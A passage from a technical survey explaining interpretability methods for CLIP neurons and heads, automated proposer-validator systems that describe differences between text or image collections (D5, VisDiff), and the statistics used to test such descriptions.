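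Gandelsman and colleagues instead measure the *second-order effect*, which passes from the neuron through the later attention heads and from there straight to the output. When a neuron is active at position *i* with strength *pᵢ*, it adds *pᵢu* to the activation there, where *u* is a fixed vector. A later head gives that position a weight *αᵢₗₕ* and multiplies its activation by the fixed matrix *Wₗₕ*. Adding up these paths over all positions and all heads in later layers gives the neuron's effect on image *I*:

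φ(*I*) = Σ (*pᵢ αᵢₗₕ*) (*P Wₗₕ u*).

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the second is a fixed direction in the shared space. The neuron's effect is therefore a weighted sum of these directions, one for each later head.

The experiments used ViT-B-32, a 12-layer version of CLIP. Replacing a whole layer's second-order effects with their average reduced ImageNet accuracy most for layers 8 to 10, which come just before the attention layers with the largest direct contributions. Each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2% of images, and replacing its effect on the other images with an average hardly changed accuracy.

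For layer 9, replacing the second-order effects of all neurons with their averages left accuracy at 29.6%, while doing the same to their indirect effects left it at 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the change. Because the 52.3% figure includes this compensation, it is closer to the accuracy the model would have if the layer's neurons stopped responding to the image. The second-order effect is better understood as a measure of what a neuron normally supplies to later heads than of how much the network depends on it.

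### Describing a neuron with a few words

Gandelsman and colleagues also found that they could approximate each neuron's effect by a single direction *r*, multiplied by a strength that depends on the image, plus a constant. Doing this for all the neurons in a layer barely reduced accuracy. The approximation still discards a lot of the variation. In layer 9, the main direction accounts for only 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects. For the indirect effects, the figure was 11.0%.

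To describe the neuron, they write its direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors:

*r* ≈ γ₁*w*₁ + γ₂*w*₂ + … + γₘ*w*ₘ.

An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the texts from a pool of up to 30,000 common English words, or from about 28,000 image descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Like TextSpan, it picks texts greedily, but it reconstructs a single direction instead of the variation in a head's output. A text's weight can be negative, which means the neuron pushes the image vector away from that text.

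The strongest words for one neuron were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which suggest winter. Another neuron's were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its top images showed both cars and boats, so it is polysemantic. Others are hard to interpret, such as the neuron with positive weights for "governance", "gravel" and "conserve" and a negative one for "genres".

The four strongest words are also only a small part of each neuron's description. Accuracy approached the original model's when each neuron had 128 texts, too many for a person to read as a summary. With small sets of texts, full image descriptions worked better than single words, but the difference disappeared as the sets grew.

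### Testing the words by misleading the model

If the same neuron writes towards both cars and boats, a picture containing the wrong extra objects might make CLIP mistake one for the other. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to test the descriptions. To make CLIP mistake a ship for a truck, for example, they would:

1. take the direction in the shared space that separates "ship" from "truck", and find the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose own directions are most closely aligned with it, in either sense;
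2. give each word in the pool a score that adds up its weights in these neurons' descriptions, with each weight multiplied by how strongly the neuron affects the choice between the classes;
3. give the 25 highest-scoring words, without synonyms of "truck", to the language model Llama 3, and have it write image descriptions that include a ship and as many of the words as possible, but no truck;
4. generate 100 images from ten of these descriptions with a text-to-image model, and remove by hand any that show a truck or lack a ship.

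They repeated the experiment three times for each of five pairs of classes. The comparisons used 100 random neurons, descriptions based on indirect effects, or the words whose text vectors were most similar to the direction between the two classes. The table shows how many images out of 100 misled CLIP on average:

| Image and wrong answer | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
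|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, classified as automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog, classified as deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird, classified as frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship, classified as truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship, classified as automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| *Mean* | *0.6* | *2.0* | *2.1* | *9.7* |

The comparison with similar words matters most because those words come from CLIP's text encoder alone. The neuron descriptions misled the model four to five times as often as those words did, so they contain information about the image encoder that the text encoder does not provide. But much of this difference comes from dogs and deer, and the results for birds and frogs varied so much between repetitions that the advantage there is uncertain.

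About nine in ten images still failed to mislead the model. Gandelsman and colleagues point to failures by the language model or the image generator, and to interactions between neurons. For instance, an object included to activate one neuron might fail to do so because another object in the picture keeps that neuron inactive. The test also combines the descriptions of 100 neurons, so it cannot show whether any one description is right. Tong and colleagues instead search for CLIP's errors using only the model's outputs.

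Using the neurons also improved segmentation slightly. Averaging the activity of the 200 most relevant neurons at each position classified 78.1% of pixels correctly, while the earlier decomposition classified 76.5% correctly in the same comparison.

The second-order lens measures only part of what a neuron does. It measures how neurons change the information that later attention heads move, but not how they change where those heads attend or how they act through other neurons.

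### Vision models without a text encoder

Both papers depend on a space that images share with text, which most vision models lack. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended the decomposition to models without such a space. The researchers were at the University of Maryland and presented the work at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference.

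Their first tool, RepDecompose, replaces the separate derivation that each architecture would otherwise need. It starts at the model's final vector and traces the computation backwards, splitting every sum into its parts until it reaches a step that isn't linear. The second tool, CompAlign, translates each part *cᵢ* into CLIP's space with its own matrix *Fᵢ*. Training minimises

1 − cos(Σ *Fᵢcᵢ*, *v*) + λ Σ ‖*Fᵢ*ᵀ*Fᵢ* − 1‖,

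averaged over images, where *v* is CLIP's vector for the same image and 1 in the second term stands for the identity matrix. The first part makes the translated vectors add up to something close to CLIP's vector. The second keeps each matrix close to a rotation or reflection, so that a property which dominates a component before translation also dominates it afterwards. Training needs images but no labels.

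The translation is only partly successful. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it on DeiT, a model trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They applied TextSpan to DeiT's components twice, first with the class vectors from DeiT's own classifier and then with CLIP's text vectors after translation. On average, only 18.5% of a component's ten leading descriptions matched exactly, though some of the others were near matches. The exact-match figure fell to 15.5% without the second part of the loss, and to 8% with a single matrix for all components.

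Balasubramanian and colleagues also argue against giving each component a single role. They found that one component may encode several properties and that many components may encode the same property, especially in models trained on ImageNet. In the larger models Swin and MaxViT, individual components did not respond strongly to any property, but groups of them could encode a property well. They therefore score every component on every property. For "location", the score measures how closely the component's output follows the model's whole output in the directions of words such as "beach", "forest" and "city".

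This partly answers the question of what heads without a clear role are doing, because a ranking can pick out useful components that have no tidy label. On a new version of Waterbirds, with birds removed from the backgrounds, the researchers averaged the ten components that scored highest for location relative to birds. Worst-group accuracy rose in all six models:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
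| CLIP (ViT-B-16) | 50.7% | 74.4% |
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% |

The method covers only direct contributions, which limits it more in some models than in others. Removing the last few layers' contributions quickly brought accuracy to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, whereas models trained on ImageNet lost accuracy gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers' contributions were removed. Focusing on the last four layers therefore suits CLIP better than it suits vision transformers in general.

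### Later tests and uses

In the most useful independent test, Gentile and colleagues at the University of Trento and other Italian institutions reran the Waterbirds experiment on ViT-L-14, setting the heads' contributions to zero instead of to their averages. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 68.0%, which confirms the effect, though it is somewhat smaller than in the original paper.

They object that TextSpan's results depend on the images used to collect a head's outputs, and that one label for a whole head is too coarse. Their method, SITH, uses no images. It breaks the head's matrix *W* into 64 directions in which the head can write, ordered by strength, and describes each with a few concepts from a public dictionary. Removing only the directions related to backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy to 70.6%, which is higher than they got when they reran TextSpan but lower than the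 72.9% Gandelsman and colleagues reported.

The two methods agree on several heads. For head 7 in layer 22, TextSpan's list includes winter, spring, autumn and summer, and SITH describes the head's strongest direction with "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For head 4 in layer 20, TextSpan's first sentence is "Image with a pair of subjects", and SITH's concepts include "two girls" and "comedy duos". Because TextSpan uses a head's outputs and SITH uses its weights, this agreement makes it less likely that the roles are artefacts of the image set. However, both methods rely on CLIP's text encoder for the descriptions, so its mistakes could affect both.

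Findings on heads that read letters also agree to some extent. TextSpan describes head 8 in layer 22 with sentences about photographs with particular letters, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that Basile et al. (2025) also found letter-reading heads in late layers.

TextSpan doesn't name the property that a head's sentences have in common. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) applies TextSpan to every head of several CLIP models, then assigns each head a concept label. It also adds a Concept Consistency Score, which measures how well a head's sentences fit its label. Researchers can use this score to compare how clear the heads' roles are across models.

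Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, extended the approach to CLIP models built on ResNet, an older design. ResNet layers apply a non-linear step after each addition, so the image vector isn't a simple sum over layers. They therefore studied only the last block and the attention heads that follow it, and split the output into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one head.

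A single direction was enough to approximate each neuron-head pair's contribution. Replacing the pairs' contributions with these approximations left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, while doing the same for whole neurons reduced it to 66.9%. The pairs were also often more specific than whole neurons. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies, and its pairing with one of the heads responded to clothing with butterflies on it. But the pairs were still polysemantic, and Bu and Gandelsman argue that a model with few heads and many concepts must represent several concepts in each head.

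Language models that generate text also avoid the need for a shared image-text space, because their final matrix already links directions in activation space to words. *Head Pursuit* (2025) uses a form of matching pursuit to score the attention heads of language and vision-language models by how well they align with a chosen set of words, such as colours or numbers. Changing the few heads with the highest scores can steer what the model writes about the chosen subject. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) relates this method to TextSpan and explains that the dictionary used in *Head Pursuit* consists of the rows of the final matrix, one for each token.

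## Describing how two collections of text differ, and testing the descriptions

TextSpan picks its labels from a fixed pool of sentences, so it misses any property the pool does not cover. A language model can write a new sentence for each case, but even if the sentence sounds right, it may be false. In January 2022, Zhong and colleagues therefore combined two models in a system that describes how one collection of texts differs from another. A *proposer* reads a few texts from each collection and suggests descriptions. A *validator* then checks how well each one holds on many more texts. Later Berkeley systems use the same design on images and the outputs of language models, and the researchers suggested using it on neurons too.

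### The proposer and the validator

Given two collections of text, A and B, the aim is to find a description *s*, such as "is military-related", that fits texts from A better than texts from B. Zhong and colleagues score a description by the probability that people judge a random text from A to be "more *s*" than a random text from B. A useless description scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

The proposer was GPT-3. Its prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens, so the researchers gave it just five texts from each collection. They also gave it a sentence to complete, which began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". They stopped the completion at the first comma or full stop and blocked words such as "group", because the description had to be a single property that the validator could check on individual texts.

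Five texts picked at random may not show how the collections differ. The researchers therefore train a classifier to tell which collection a text comes from. They draw ten sets of texts from the 5% it classifies most confidently, ten from the top 20% and ten from the whole collection. Two completions for each set give 60 candidate descriptions.

The validator is UnifiedQA, one of the models on which Burns and colleagues tested CCS. It reads a text *a* from A and a text *b* from B and answers whether *a* is more *s* than *b*. It then answers the same question with the texts swapped. If *V* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score for the pair is

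½ (*V*(*s*, *a*, *b*) − *V*(*s*, *b*, *a*) + 1).

A validator that answers "yes" in both orders gives a score of ½, so a general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't help a candidate. The system averages this score over 400 random pairs and outputs the five best candidates.

Neither model had been trained for these tasks, so the researchers created training data. They compiled 302 properties with GPT-3's help, such as ending in the word "yay" and supporting universal healthcare. GPT-3 wrote texts with each property, and three crowdworkers checked every text. The researchers then fine-tuned the proposer to name a property from five texts that have it and five that do not, and the validator to recognise which of two texts has a given property.

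### How often the descriptions matched human ones

The benchmark consists of 54 classification tasks for which people had already described the positive class, for example as texts about sports. The system had to describe how the positive examples differ from the negative ones. The researchers compared its five descriptions with the human ones, without knowing which version of the system had produced them, and counted the best rating for each task:

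| System | Same meaning | Close | Only correlated | Unrelated | Same or close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) alone | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% |
| With fine-tuned validator | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% |
| With fine-tuned proposer and validator | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% |
| The same, with 175 billion parameters | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% |

A version that could only choose among the 302 training properties reached 19%, so the fine-tuned proposer was not just repeating its training data. The best system's 76% counts the best of five descriptions. If only the top-ranked description counts, the result falls to 59%, and just 13 of the 54 descriptions have the same meaning as a human one. Zhong and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned proposer without the validator, so the table doesn't show how much re-ranking still adds after fine-tuning.

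The human descriptions were not always right either. Researchers had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "objective" class as plot summaries of films and the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews. The sentences did come from those sources, according to the paper that introduced SUBJ, yet both descriptions count as "unrelated" in the table.

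For a dataset of spam messages, the system described spam as having more hyperlinks. The researchers then tested whether a classifier trained on the dataset relied on links. They gave it ten of their own work messages that contained links, and it classified all ten as spam. When they removed the links, it classified none of them as spam. Because the researchers changed only the links, this small experiment shows that the links caused the spam classifications.

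To compare the system with a person, one of the researchers read 20 texts from each of ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences and wrote a description of each cluster. Based on crowdworkers' judgments, his descriptions scored 0.77 on average and the system's scored 0.80. He had picked the best of the system's five descriptions himself, so the comparison is between a person working alone and a person choosing from the system's suggestions.

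### Adding the user's goal

The 2022 system looks for any difference, including ones of no use to the user. Someone who compares high-scoring and low-scoring essays to learn about writing style learns nothing from the description "achieves higher scores", although it is true. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) adds the user's goal to the proposer's prompt. Ruiqi Zhong, Klein, Steinhardt and their co-authors call this task D5 and judge a result on its validity and relevance.

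*Validity* is the difference between how often the description holds in A and how often it holds in B:

*V*(*s*) = mean of *T*(*s*, *a*) over A − mean of *T*(*s*, *b*) over B.

*T* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how certain three crowdworkers are, on average, that the description is true of a text. If every case is clear-cut and the description holds for 40% of A and 25% of B, the validity is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Because each text is now judged by itself, a comparison such as "contains longer sentences" would make no sense, so GPT-3 rewrites it as "contains long sentences".

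*Relevance* is a rating of 0, 1 or 2. For the question about writing style, "write in first person" gets 2, "use the word 'I'" gets 1 and "argue for abortion" gets 0.

The proposer now receives up to 25 texts from each collection and again produces 60 candidates. The validator is Flan-T5, another language model, which the researchers fine-tuned on crowdworkers' ratings of 3,138 pairs of a description and a text. It estimates each candidate's validity, and the system discards candidates with a p-value above 0.001.

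The researchers built two benchmarks. SynD5 has 300 artificial problems in which the collections differ in the property the user asks about and, more obviously, in another one. If the goal is to compare topics, A might be in English and mostly about sports, and B in French and mostly about art. The correct answer is then "is sports-related" and not "is in English". These are the shares of correct answers with two different proposers:

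| Proposer | Goal and validator | Validator only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

The goal and the validator each help, and they help most together. The figures are low partly because an answer counted only if another language model judged it equivalent to the reference. When similar answers also counted, the best system reached 53%, compared with 24% for GPT-4 with neither aid. On a version of the test made from *New York Times* articles, GPT-4 with both aids gave an equivalent answer 55% of the time.

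The other benchmark, OpenD5, contains 675 real problems from business, the social sciences, the humanities, health and machine learning, with 4.4 million texts. Nobody knows the correct answers, so people have to evaluate what a system finds. Three of the researchers rated candidates for 100 of the problems and found 79% fully relevant when the proposer had the goal, compared with 52% when it did not. Their average rating was 1.68 with the goal and 1.20 without it. Crowdworkers saw a much smaller benefit, with averages of 1.56 and 1.44.

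These are some of the findings, with the validity according to crowdworkers and according to the automatic validator:

| Texts | Description that holds more often | Crowdworkers | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's speeches on immigrants, compared with Obama's | "refers to illegal immigrants as criminals" | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary, compared with Air Canada's | "mentions lack of legroom" | 0.16 | 0.38 |
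| Happy moments described by women, compared with men's | "mentions children or family" | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| News headlines from 2020, compared with 2019 | "discusses coronavirus-related topics" | 0.21 | 0.27 |

None of these is surprising, but they are specific enough for people to check.

### Testing a description as a hypothesis

Suppose a description holds for 80 of 200 texts from A (40%) and 50 of 200 from B (25%). The gap of 15 percentage points could be due to which texts happened to be in the samples. If both collections really had the same rate, the best estimate of it would be 130/400, or 32.5%, and the standard error of the gap would be

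√(0.325 × 0.675 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.047.

The observed gap is 3.2 times as large. A two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, gives a p-value of about 0.0014, so a gap at least this large would appear by chance about once in 700 tries.

That is strong evidence if the description was chosen in advance, but much weaker evidence if the description was the best of 60 candidates. With 60 independent tests of false descriptions, the probability that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The *Bonferroni correction* accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/60 ≈ 0.0008, and the description narrowly fails. With 400 texts from each collection and the same percentages, p falls to about 0.000006 and the description passes.

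The D5 researchers use one-sided tests, which check only whether the rate is higher in A. This halves the p-value in the example to 0.0007, low enough to pass even with 200 texts from each collection. A one-sided test is appropriate only if the researcher chooses the direction before looking at the test data.

Even after correcting for the number of tests, a description needs to be tested on *held-out data*, texts that played no part in producing it. The proposer suggests a description because it fits the texts in the prompt, so its fit on those texts is no evidence that it holds in general. D5 splits each collection into an exploration half and a validation half. The proposer and the automatic validator use only the exploration half, and crowdworkers judge texts from the validation half.

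Held-out data also makes the correction less severe. If a researcher uses the exploration half to narrow 60 candidates to five, they need to run only five tests on the validation half, and the threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01. A p-value of 0.0014 would then be low enough.

The system produced 3,296 discoveries on OpenD5, far too many for crowdworkers to check. The researchers selected 21 that were relevant, easy to judge and likely to reach a low p-value with fewer than 200 texts, and spent about $1,500 on testing them. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among those accepted, in this case to 10%. It sorts the *m* p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest *k* for which

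*pₖ* ≤ 0.10 × *k*/*m*.

The *k* discoveries with the lowest p-values then pass. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* reports that 13 of the 21 passed. The thirteenth, that headlines from 2010 mention disasters and crimes more often than those from 2014, had a p-value of 0.070. The formula's limit for it is 0.062, so it should have narrowly failed. The other 12 pass comfortably. Because the researchers picked candidates that were likely to succeed, the result does not show what share of the 3,296 discoveries is true.

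### When the validator is wrong

A p-value covers the chance selection of texts, but not mistakes in judging them. Suppose a validator recognises a property in 90% of the texts that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that do not. If the true rate is *r*, the measured rate will be

0.9*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*).

True rates of 40% and 25% become 42% and 30%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 12. With 200 texts in each collection, the p-value rises from 0.0014 to about 0.012.

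Errors that differ between the collections are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. For example, the true rate might be 25% in both collections, but the validator might wrongly report the property in 30% of the texts without it in A and 10% of those in B. It would then measure rates of 45% and 30%, and more data would make this false difference look more certain.

In the D5 study, the automatic validator ordered the 13 accepted discoveries fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between its validity scores and the crowdworkers'. However, its scores averaged 0.29 and the crowdworkers' only 0.12. Some of this gap may come from cautious ratings, since "likely yes" counts as 0.75, but a user who relied on the validator alone would overestimate most of the differences between the collections.

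Training a proposer on such scores carries the same risk. In a small experiment, Flan-T5 proposed and scored candidate descriptions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the ones it had scored highest. The validity of its descriptions rose from 0.22 to 0.37 by its own scoring, but only from 0.07 to 0.10 by crowdworkers' scoring.

Newer language models often agree well with people on clearly stated properties. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), a person reviewed 1,095 automatic judgments of whether an output met a given requirement and agreed with 95.6% of them. The researchers sampled positive and negative judgments equally where they could, so an automatic judge that nearly always gave the same answer would not have scored this well.

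Agreement is lower when a property is hard to define. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how language models respond when a user disagrees with them. On the label for what happened to the model's original claim, the automatic judge and a person reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people reached only 0.54, so most of the difficulty seems to lie in the label. D5 produced similar cases, such as whether "I woke up this morning" satisfies "mentions people".

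High agreement can also be misleading. If 5% of texts have a property, a validator that always answers "no" agrees with people 95% of the time but never finds the property. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports high agreement and low detection for language models that check grammar test items. None of these models was more useful than a single human judge.

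*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines how labelling errors affect conclusions. It compares the results of the same analysis using correct labels and a language model's labels, for example when testing whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The two sets of labels can lead to different conclusions about whether there is a significant difference, which party has the higher rate, or how large the difference is. Researchers can guard against this by having people label a random sample from each collection and comparing the validator's error rates on the two samples.

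### A true difference need not be a cause

People can confirm a difference on held-out texts without explaining it. Women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's, but this does not show that family matters more to women's happiness. The D5 researchers point out that women might mention other people more often in general. Crowdworkers who associate women with family could also have marked accounts as mentioning family when they did not.

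A made-up example shows how the first explanation would work. Suppose 60% of the women's accounts and 40% of the men's mention another person, and half of these accounts in each group mention family. Family then comes up in 30% of all the women's accounts and 20% of all the men's, a real gap of 10 points. But among accounts that mention another person, the rate is 50% in both groups, with no gap.

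*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) builds this kind of comparison into the search by accounting for other variables that the researcher names. It can help only with alternative explanations that somebody has thought of. Experiments give much better evidence of a cause where they are possible, as with the links in the spam messages.

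### Statistical models with sentences as parameters

Comparing two collections is a special case of describing patterns in a dataset, which may contain many groups or change over time. The usual statistical models describe such patterns with long lists of numbers that someone has to interpret. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) replace some of those numbers with sentences.

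Each sentence φ, which they call a *predicate*, has the value 1 for texts of which it is true and 0 for all others, according to a language model. Each predicate also has a weight *w*. The model gives every text *x* in the dataset a probability proportional to

exp(*w*₁φ₁(*x*) + *w*₂φ₂(*x*) + …).

In the paper's example, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. If the dataset had one text of each kind, their probabilities would be:

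| Text | Weighted sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sports, not in English | 3 | 94.6% |
| Another topic, not in English | 0 | 4.7% |
| Sports, in English | −2 | 0.6% |
| Another topic, in English | −5 | 0.03% |

The researchers build three kinds of model on this formula:

- In *clustering*, each cluster has one predicate. A text in a cluster of *n* texts has a probability of 1/*n*, so the model favours specific predicates over ones that are true of almost everything.
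- In a *time series*, the weights change over time, and a penalty on sudden changes keeps the trends smooth.
- In *classification*, the predicates are the inputs to a logistic regression that predicts which group a text belongs to. With two groups and one predicate, this amounts to describing the difference between two collections.

The weights are easy to fit, but nobody can improve a sentence by gradient descent. The algorithm therefore begins with directions in the vector space of a text-embedding model, and turns them into words afterwards:

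1. It represents each predicate by a direction, uses the dot product with a text's vector in place of the 0 or 1, and fits the directions by gradient descent.
2. It sorts sample texts by their dot product with a direction and asks a language model what the texts at the high end have in common.
3. It ranks the suggested sentences by how closely their values of 0 and 1 correlate with the dot products.
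4. It finds the least useful predicate, fits a new direction for it, and chooses whichever of the five best new sentences fits the data best. It repeats this step ten times.

For datasets with known topics, places or languages, the researchers measured how well the predicates recovered these categories. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a category's texts that a predicate finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The averages were:

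| Method | Clustering | Time series | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model for predicates directly | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Without step 4 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Trying random suggestions instead of using directions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

K-means, which produces clusters without descriptions, scored 0.65, so limiting each cluster to what one sentence can express barely lowered the score on average. Some predicates still matched their category poorly. On one dataset, the closest match to "artist" was "music", with an F1 score of 0.37, and animals and plants shared a single predicate.

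Zhong and colleagues also applied the models to data with no reference answers. The time series showed that requests for stories and other creative writing made up a growing share of the questions people put to ChatGPT. The clustering recovered all five subject areas in a set of competition maths problems after the researchers asked for clusters based on the skills needed. One cluster's description was "requires geometric reasoning", although most such problems contain neither "geometric" nor "reasoning".

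The method is slow because a language model has to judge every candidate description on every text. Clustering 1,024 conversations took about 100,000 language model calls. Some clusters overlapped, and some subclusters did not belong under their parent cluster. In these applications, the researchers judged the benefit over older methods only by eye.

### Machine-generated hypotheses since 2025

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, also find numerical patterns first and describe them afterwards. They train a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings and select the features that best predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. A language model then describes each selected feature, and the description becomes a hypothesis about what drives the outcome. This method uses the whole dataset to choose which patterns to describe, whereas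 the proposer in the 2022 design reads only five texts from each collection at a time and can easily miss a rare pattern.

On synthetic datasets, Movva and colleagues' method recovered known hypotheses with an F1 score at least 0.06 higher than the comparison methods. They also report new findings on two well-studied questions, how the parties differ in Congressional speeches and what makes people engage with online headlines. *Position* (2025), a paper on the proper uses of sparse autoencoders, cites this work as evidence that these autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. It argues that many simpler methods are available for working with concepts a researcher can already name.

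Researchers now generate many more hypotheses, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes formal statistical testing on the same scale. In practice, standards differ widely. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts a difference between two datasets as "valid" if a language model finds the property more often in one of them by over 1 percentage point. With 200 texts per dataset and a property that holds for a quarter of them, the standard error of the difference is more than 4 points, so this rule is meaningful only for large samples. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) stays closer to the Berkeley design, with a blinded test on held-out data and a proposer that typically reads 20 pairs of outputs.

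*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) uses the strictest standard. A hypothesis must predict the outcome in a regression on held-out data, with p below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction. Experts also review the hypotheses each method accepts, and the share they reject counts as that method's false discovery rate.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *HypoBench*, a set of 194 datasets covering seven real tasks and five synthetic ones, to compare methods. They tested six methods with four language models and concluded that existing methods can find patterns that are valid and new.

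## Describing differences between image sets and between language models

In 2024, Dunlap and colleagues presented VisDiff at CVPR, a computer vision conference. VisDiff compares collections of images as Zhong and colleagues compared collections of text, but it first has to connect the images with words. It keeps the proposer and the validator, though Dunlap and colleagues call the validator a ranker. VibeCheck applies a similar design to two language models' answers to the same prompts.

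### How VisDiff compares two sets of images

Given two sets of images, A and B, VisDiff looks for descriptions that are true of A more often than of B:

1. It draws 20 random images from each set, and the model BLIP-2 writes a caption for each image.
2. GPT-4 reads the captions and lists concepts that fit A better than B. VisDiff repeats the first two steps with new samples and pools the candidates.
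3. CLIP compares every candidate with every image in both sets, and VisDiff ranks the candidates by how well they separate A from B.

To rank the candidate descriptions, CLIP computes the cosine similarity between each image and each description. A description's score is its AUROC, the probability that a random image from A is more similar to the description than a random image from B. Suppose "horse racing" has similarities of 0.30 and 0.24 with two images from A, and 0.26 and 0.20 with two from B. The image from A has the higher similarity in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75.

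CLIP encodes each image only once, whereas a model that answers questions about images would have to process every image again for each candidate.

VisDiff also uses a t-test with a threshold of 0.05 to drop candidates whose CLIP similarities to the images do not differ significantly between the sets. That threshold is lenient for 30 candidates, and the data are not held out, because CLIP also scores the images whose captions were used to generate the candidates.

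### The benchmark and what captions leave out

VisDiffBench contains 187 pairs of image sets with a known difference. In 37 pairs, the sets differ mostly in style, for example cartoons versus ordinary photographs. For the other 150, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences, and the researchers retrieved the top 100 images from Bing for each sentence. In an easy pair, one set shows dogs playing in a park and the other shows cats doing the same. A medium pair compares SUVs with sedans on the road, and a hard pair compares people practising yoga in the mountains with people meditating there.

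GPT-4 also graded the answers, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. On a sample of 200 descriptions, its grades had a correlation of 0.80 with the average grades of four people. The table shows the average grade of the top description, followed by the average of the best grade among the top five, both in per cent:

| Proposer | Ranker | Style | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
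| GPT-4, from captions | CLIP | 78 / 96 | 88 / 99 | 75 / 86 | 61 / 80 |
| GPT-4V, from images | CLIP | 86 / 92 | 95 / 100 | 75 / 87 | 57 / 74 |
| LLaVA-1.5, from images | CLIP | 27 / 39 | 71 / 81 | 39 / 49 | 28 / 43 |
| BLIP-2, from the difference between average image vectors | CLIP | 68 / 85 | 48 / 69 | 13 / 33 | 12 / 23 |
| GPT-4, from captions | LLaVA-1.5, from images | 78 / 88 | 78 / 99 | 58 / 80 | 38 / 62 |
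| GPT-4, from captions | Vicuna-1.5, from captions | 42 / 70 | 60 / 92 | 49 / 77 | 31 / 61 |

The first row shows VisDiff in its final form. Partial matches count for half, so its 61% on hard pairs is not the share of fully correct answers. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did better than proposing from captions on easy pairs and about equally well on medium ones, although the paper says that captions beat the alternatives by a large margin throughout. GPT-4V received all 40 images in a single grid, which may have removed detail it needed for the hard pairs. Dunlap and colleagues chose captions because that method gave the best results on hard pairs and cost less.

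Captions lose visual information. The rankers in the last two rows both answer yes-or-no questions, but one is given the images and the other only their captions. Using captions lowered the top description's grade by 7 to 18 points on the easy, medium and hard pairs, and by 36 points on differences of style, which a caption can easily omit. The two rankers also use different models, which may explain part of the drop.

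VisDiff limits this problem by ranking candidate differences against the images themselves, but GPT-4 is unlikely to propose a property that no caption mentions. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) gave the proposer richer, graph-based descriptions of the two sets and got better results in five of six cases. It also replaced VisDiff's three rounds of 10 candidates with two rounds of 15, so the descriptions may not account for the whole improvement.

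Real image sets are rarely as clean as those in the benchmark. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between the two sets of each hard pair, the top description's average grade fell from 63% to 49%.

### Why classifiers do worse on ImageNetV2

In 2019, other researchers built ImageNetV2, a new set of test images, by imitating the process that had produced ImageNet. Models trained on ImageNet were still 11–14% less accurate on the new images, and the reasons remained unclear. When Dunlap and colleagues compared the two datasets with VisDiff, its top description of ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram".

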